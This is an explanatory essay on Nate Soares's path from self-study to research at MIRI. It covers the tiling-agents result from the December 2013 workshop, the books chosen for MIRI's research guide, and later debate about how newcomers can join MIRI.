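In October, Soares was trying to make progress on at least two projects a day, and warned readers not to fill their schedules as he had. By January he reported far more stress than usual. He had lost a little weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. By his own assessment, his work at Google had slipped from "exemplary" to "good". He intended to slow down, partly for the sake of his job. He thought somebody else could keep up his pace for much longer if they were willing to tolerate the stress, but he didn't plan to try.

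### The December workshop

MIRI invited Soares to the first two days of a research workshop that ran from 14 to 20 December, and told him he could stay longer if things went well. They did, and he helped Benja Fallenstein find a result on tiling agents.

Because of Löb's theorem, an agent that keeps building successors may run out of theories it can trust. One way around this is an endless series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., in which each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. Marcello Herreshoff had already constructed such a series, but *Results from MIRI’s December workshop* (Fallenstein, 2013) explained why every series of this kind also proves false statements.

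Suppose each agent in a line wants somebody to press a button eventually, and presses it only if it can't prove that a later agent will. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have proved that a later agent will. It trusts that whatever its successor proves is true, so it concludes that someone will press the button either way, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

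The participants found that the falsehoods disappear if each theory proves only that the next one is consistent. An agent that knows T₁ is consistent can still believe any sentence T₁ proves of the form "no number has property X", where a computer can check any particular number. If such a sentence were false, some number would have the property, and T₁ could prove that by calculation, so it would contradict itself. If the world is computable, these sentences include "the world is not destroyed before time n", but not "someone eventually presses the button".

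Soares and Fallenstein's result combined this idea with a different approach to tiling to handle other kinds of goals. Fallenstein called it "Fallenstein's monster" because it looked "rather grafted together", and hoped to find something prettier soon. Soares wrote it up, and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists him as the report's sole author. After four months of study, he had contributed to a real, though provisional, result.

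In early January MIRI made him an unpaid research associate, and by 1 April he was working there full-time. About a year after the workshop, he reported having written twelve papers, nine as the main author. He also kept working on the same problem. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced his "Tiling agents in causal graphs", which builds on a paper he wrote with Fallenstein.

We can't tell how much Soares's study method contributed to his progress, because nobody with the same background and hours tried a different one. He already had a computer science degree and a talent for mathematics. For years he had spent most of his evenings and weekends on side projects, so he could use that time to study without giving up his job. He lived with two close friends, so he had company even when he spent all day in his room with a book.

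He also had useful connections. Muehlhauser read his reviews and recommended books to him, and Soares had begun donating to MIRI at about the time he began studying. He acknowledged that he succeeded partly because he had "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people". Someone who had learned just as much in private might never have been invited to the workshop. These connections explain how Soares got in better than they explain what he did there, since he could hardly have written up the monster without understanding the logic behind it. But he had an experienced collaborator, and the field was so young that a newcomer had much less to read before reaching an open problem than in model theory.

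Soares didn't think he had caught up with MIRI's other researchers. When a commenter asked in January why he didn't leave Google to work for MIRI, he answered that MIRI could afford few full-time researchers and that he shouldn't be its first choice, because others were just as driven and knew far more.

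## What the research guide took from the reviews

In November 2014, seven months after he joined MIRI full-time, Soares described MIRI's open problems in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, along with the books and papers a newcomer would need to understand them. MIRI announced that the guide replaced Helm's course list and promised to update the guide regularly. Soares also posted a copy on LessWrong but kept only the version on MIRI's website current, and the two now differ in several places.

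### A narrower list

Helm had listed whatever seemed useful, but Soares told a commenter that he included only prerequisites "directly necessary to learning and understanding our active technical research". He dropped functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning, along with *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Helm had ended *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* by telling readers to look into formal epistemology, game theory, decision theory and deep learning as well. Soares gave decision theory its own section, which included a game theory textbook he admitted he hadn't read, but he left out deep learning.

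The guide starts with the basics: set theory, computability and logic, and probability. It then covers the research areas, with papers for each in a suggested order. In 2014 the areas were tiling agents, corrigibility (building a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it), logical uncertainty, decision theory, value learning (getting a system to learn what people want) and naturalized induction (how a system can learn about a world it is part of). The guide then lists optional mathematical tools and, finally, some books on why the research matters.

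Soares used simple examples to show that some of these problems were hard even in theory. In one, somebody drops a ball into a machine with two exits. Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about which machine it is, but not logical uncertainty, where a person knows exactly how the machine works but hasn't had time to figure out where the ball will come out.

For decision theory, Soares wrote a program containing an agent with three actions, One, Two and Three, which lead to low, medium and high outcomes respectively. The agent wrongly believes that Two leads to the high outcome, so it chooses Two and gets the medium one. Three seems to be the best action, but the program is deterministic and will never choose it, so it isn't clear what "if it had chosen Three" means. Soares thought no existing theory answered this satisfactorily.

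Provability logic belongs to the same section because MIRI used it to study agents that reason about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays. A paper on Soares's list, by Barasz and colleagues, considers players that decide by trying to prove things about each other. Suppose A cooperates exactly when it can prove that B will, and B does the same with A. It looks as if each will wait for the other forever. If A and B stand for "A cooperates" and "B cooperates", then

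A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

A proof that both agents cooperate would supply a proof that each one does, and then both would cooperate. The theory can carry out this argument, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B). Löb's theorem stops an agent from trusting its successor, but here it implies that the theory proves both agents cooperate.

Soares asked readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". They should skip what they already knew, switch research areas if one bored them, and find a better textbook if they disliked his. He thought the shortest path to a job at MIRI was to study the material, go to a few meetings of a local MIRIx group, and then show at a MIRI workshop that they could contribute. He had done roughly the same himself, apart from the local group.

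### What happened to each book

*Anna's votes on the list A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, a Goodreads reader's list of the guide's 19 books, includes five that Soares studied between August 2013 and February 2014.

| Book | What Soares had advised | Place in the guide | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Computability and Logic* | Add it to the list | Basics, chapters 1–18 | Matches his review |
| *Naïve Set Theory* | Look for a newer book | Basics | Unexplained |
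| *Model Theory* | No review; unfinished | Chapters 1–2 on LessWrong, another book on MIRI's website | Soares explained it |
| *The Logic of Provability* | No review; unfinished | Decision theory, chapters 1–5, and 6–9 for enthusiasts | MIRI's research used it |
| *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists* | Read the first two chapters | Optional tool | Narrower criterion |
| *Linear Algebra Done Right* | Keep it | Optional tool | Narrower criterion |
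| *Heuristics and Biases* | Read selected papers | Absent | Narrower criterion |
| *Cognitive Science* | Replace it | Absent | Matches his review, but the criterion would exclude it anyway |

Soares explained the change to *Model Theory* most directly. He called the book "rather brutal" and said that readers needed only about the first two chapters for the work on tiling, and could learn that material more easily from an introduction to logic. On MIRI's website he recommended Herbert Enderton's introduction. When a reader asked which of the two books to use, he answered that Enderton's alone was enough.

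*Computability and Logic* is the clearest case of a book that moved from a review into the guide. The guide's choice of chapters also matches the 2013 review, in which Soares considered everything after chapter 18 optional. He wrote in the same review that the book hadn't been very useful to him, so he was presumably thinking of readers who knew less about computation. One commenter on the guide concluded that the book had replaced three textbooks, by Mendelson, Sipser and Cutland. But Sipser's is still on the Goodreads list, and the guide has an optional entry on computability and complexity, so Sipser's book probably just moved to that entry.

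MIRI's research explains the addition of *The Logic of Provability* better than the reviews do. In his 2013 review of Halmos, Soares made a "wild guess" that logic, model theory and provability theory mattered more to AI research than set theory did. By 2014 he was working on the problems himself and no longer had to guess. He still put set theory first, because mathematicians formalize most of modern mathematics in it.

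Halmos's book stayed in the guide, although Soares had asked for a modern replacement. He may not have found one, or may have decided that the old book was good enough. A 2019 list of the main changes to the guide since mid-2015 didn't mention Halmos.

Before Soares wrote the guide, MIRI may have dropped both psychology books he had reviewed. The commenter who compared the two lists named several books that had disappeared, including *The Oxford Handbook of Thinking and Reasoning* and *Thinking and Deciding*, but neither of the reviewed psychology books. This suggests that MIRI had already replaced the reviewed books with these two, as Muehlhauser had offered to do with Bermúdez's. The commenter expected an introduction to Yudkowsky's collected essays to recommend the newer pair instead.

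So the reviews probably influenced two or three entries. The narrower criterion explains most of the rest, and Soares might have chosen the same books even if he had never reviewed any of them.

### The missing AI textbook

In 2014 the guide to an AI research program included no textbook on AI. A commenter who was trying to build a general AI in their spare time thought this was absurd, and wanted Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* among the basics. The commenter argued that real AI programs have to simplify things to run at all, and that a theory of safety is useless if those simplifications break its assumptions.

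Soares answered with his comparison to Shannon's chess procedure, which had required no knowledge of the game-playing tricks of 1950. He thought knowledge of modern AI wasn't crucial yet but would be later.

The commenter replied with an idea from the textbook. A program looking for a route of k steps, with b choices at each step, examines about bᵏ routes if it searches forward from the start. If it searches from both ends until the two searches meet, it examines only about 2bᵏᐟ². With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 instead of a million. The commenter argued that MIRI should also work from both ends, letting practical designs guide the theory. Soares answered that MIRI was still working out what the goal was, which is a fair reply because searching backward requires a known goal.

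Kaj Sotala questioned the chess comparison because Shannon at least knew the rules of chess, whereas MIRI might build its theory on an account of rational choice that practical AI research would later show to be flawed. Soares agreed that researchers needed to understand computation, but thought a modern AI textbook was more like a manual for a 1950s programming language than the rules of chess. He added that other approaches to safety would make more use of practical AI, and that MIRI had only three full-time researchers.

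The critic eventually got much of what they wanted. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* soon reappeared near the bottom of the guide. In 2016 MIRI added a second research agenda, on machine learning. On MIRI's website, Soares now includes statistics, machine learning and AI among the basics, though he still describes most of the work as theoretical and recommends studying AI mainly for context.

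### Readers who followed him

Two commenters on the guide found they were both about a quarter of the way through its discrete mathematics textbook and agreed to find a way to study together. Others wrote reviews, as Soares had.

In 2015 a software developer named David set out to review every book in the guide, inspired by "how Nate did it". He had studied university mathematics for only about two months. He spent at least as much time on other sources as on Halmos's book, and twice put it down to finish another book. Eventually he postponed the exercises until he had learned to write proofs. David liked the book but thought MIRI should probably replace it in the guide. He wanted an easier book, rather than a newer one as Soares had. This difference would be expected if Soares's background had made the book seem easier to him than it is.

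David's commenters helped him much as Soares's had helped Soares. He had taken Halmos's "one-to-one" to mean a function that pairs off two sets with nothing left over on either side, and they persuaded him that it has only its usual, weaker meaning. One reader who had finished the book four months earlier had found it very difficult at times, but was increasingly glad to have read it.

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, went much further in his series *Becoming Stronger*. He began with Halmos in 2018 and went on to Russell and Norvig, Axler, and *Computability and Logic*. He called the series "My journey through the MIRI research guide", but it grew to 22 posts and covered material well outside the guide, such as differential equations, economics and Euclid. He did every exercise in the chapters of *Computability and Logic* that he completed, but skipped the last eight. He found Soares's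 introduction to model theory extremely helpful.

Turner also quoted Soares on recursive functions, then explained something that had confused him for days. A search by minimization may never end, and he didn't see how a function could be computable if it sometimes gave no answer. He eventually realized that a procedure only has to find the answer when there is one, but he understood this properly only when he returned to the book several months later.

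In a more recent LessWrong discussion, a user who had talked to both Soares and Turner credited their progress to technical study and a habit of stopping to find a concrete example where most people would gloss over the details. The user said the two men also noticed which ways of thinking worked, tried to face their own shortcomings, and found ways to handle the emotional difficulties. Above all, the user said, they worked enormously hard, for the equivalent of one or two years full-time over three to five years. That is about four to eight times the 500 hours Soares spent on his first books. The explanation is plausible, but it starts from two people who succeeded. Others may have had the same habits and worked as hard without succeeding, and they are less likely to come up in such a discussion.

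A reader's review may also have led to a change in the guide. In July 2017 somebody reviewed *Mathematics for Computer Science* on LessWrong and suggested it for the guide. By March 2019 MIRI had replaced the guide's old discrete mathematics textbook with it.

### Could the same person still be hired?

In 2019 a LessWrong user asked what would happen to a Nate Soares who discovered the site that year. The user chose him because he had written so openly about his path, though he might be an outlier. By the user's count, MIRI had hired no new mathematicians since mid-2017. The user suggested several possible reasons:

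- MIRI had stopped holding the kind of workshop at which Soares had proved himself.
- It kept most of its new research private, so outsiders had more trouble learning about it or contributing to it.
- It had a larger team and could be more selective.
- It had started new projects that needed engineers.
- Other organizations now worked on AI safety, and one of them might hire him first.

MIRI had far more money than in 2013, so a shortage of money wasn't the reason. It was also still growing, and added eight research staff in 2018 and 2019. But the guide was no longer the obvious way to join. In March 2019 MIRI added a notice advising programmers to apply for its workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs, which required no familiarity with its research. Someone in Soares's position in 2019 might therefore have joined as an engineer without reading any of the books.

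Nobody from MIRI answered the question directly. One reader with a similar background had found Soares's story soon after discovering LessWrong in 2018. This reader concluded that MIRI was "full" in the way a person is full after a meal, and decided to get a mathematics degree instead.

The 2019 notice also included advice from Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, for people who still wanted to study the theory. He had found the introductory course in every area of mathematics useful and the later courses much less useful. He also advised people to learn enough to understand all the fixed-point theorems. A fixed point is something that an operation leaves unchanged, as squaring leaves 1 unchanged. The self-referential sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem is also a fixed point, in a looser sense.

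Another MIRI researcher, who joined in 2015, later wrote of having read basically none of the books in the guide, but believed that Soares had learned a lot from them. The researcher advised people to talk to someone at MIRI before spending two years studying mathematics in order to apply for a job there. The researcher's experience suggests that the guide was one way to prepare for the work rather than a set of requirements.

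According to the LessWrong post *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, by early 2022 MIRI no longer seemed to be running internships or workshops and was publishing much less. Anyone trying this kind of research would probably need savings for 3 to 12 months and would learn little that other employers valued. One commenter replied that MIRI's internships and workshops hadn't produced many new theorists. The field had no agreed methods, so people who couldn't find their own way into it might not be suited to the work. The post's author objected that expecting people to find their own way partly selects for those who have savings or live near San Francisco. Soares kept his salary at Google while he studied, so his case doesn't show that ability alone was enough.

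The guide is still on MIRI's website, but MIRI hasn't kept its promise to update it regularly. The guide's most recent notice, from June 2022, describes it as only lightly updated since 2015 and directs readers to newer introductions. At the time, MIRI was doing "less hiring (though not zero hiring)". MIRI's interests have also broadened. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a MIRI research agenda on AI governance from about May 2025. It is unclear whether MIRI would still hire a mathematician to work on the guide's problems.
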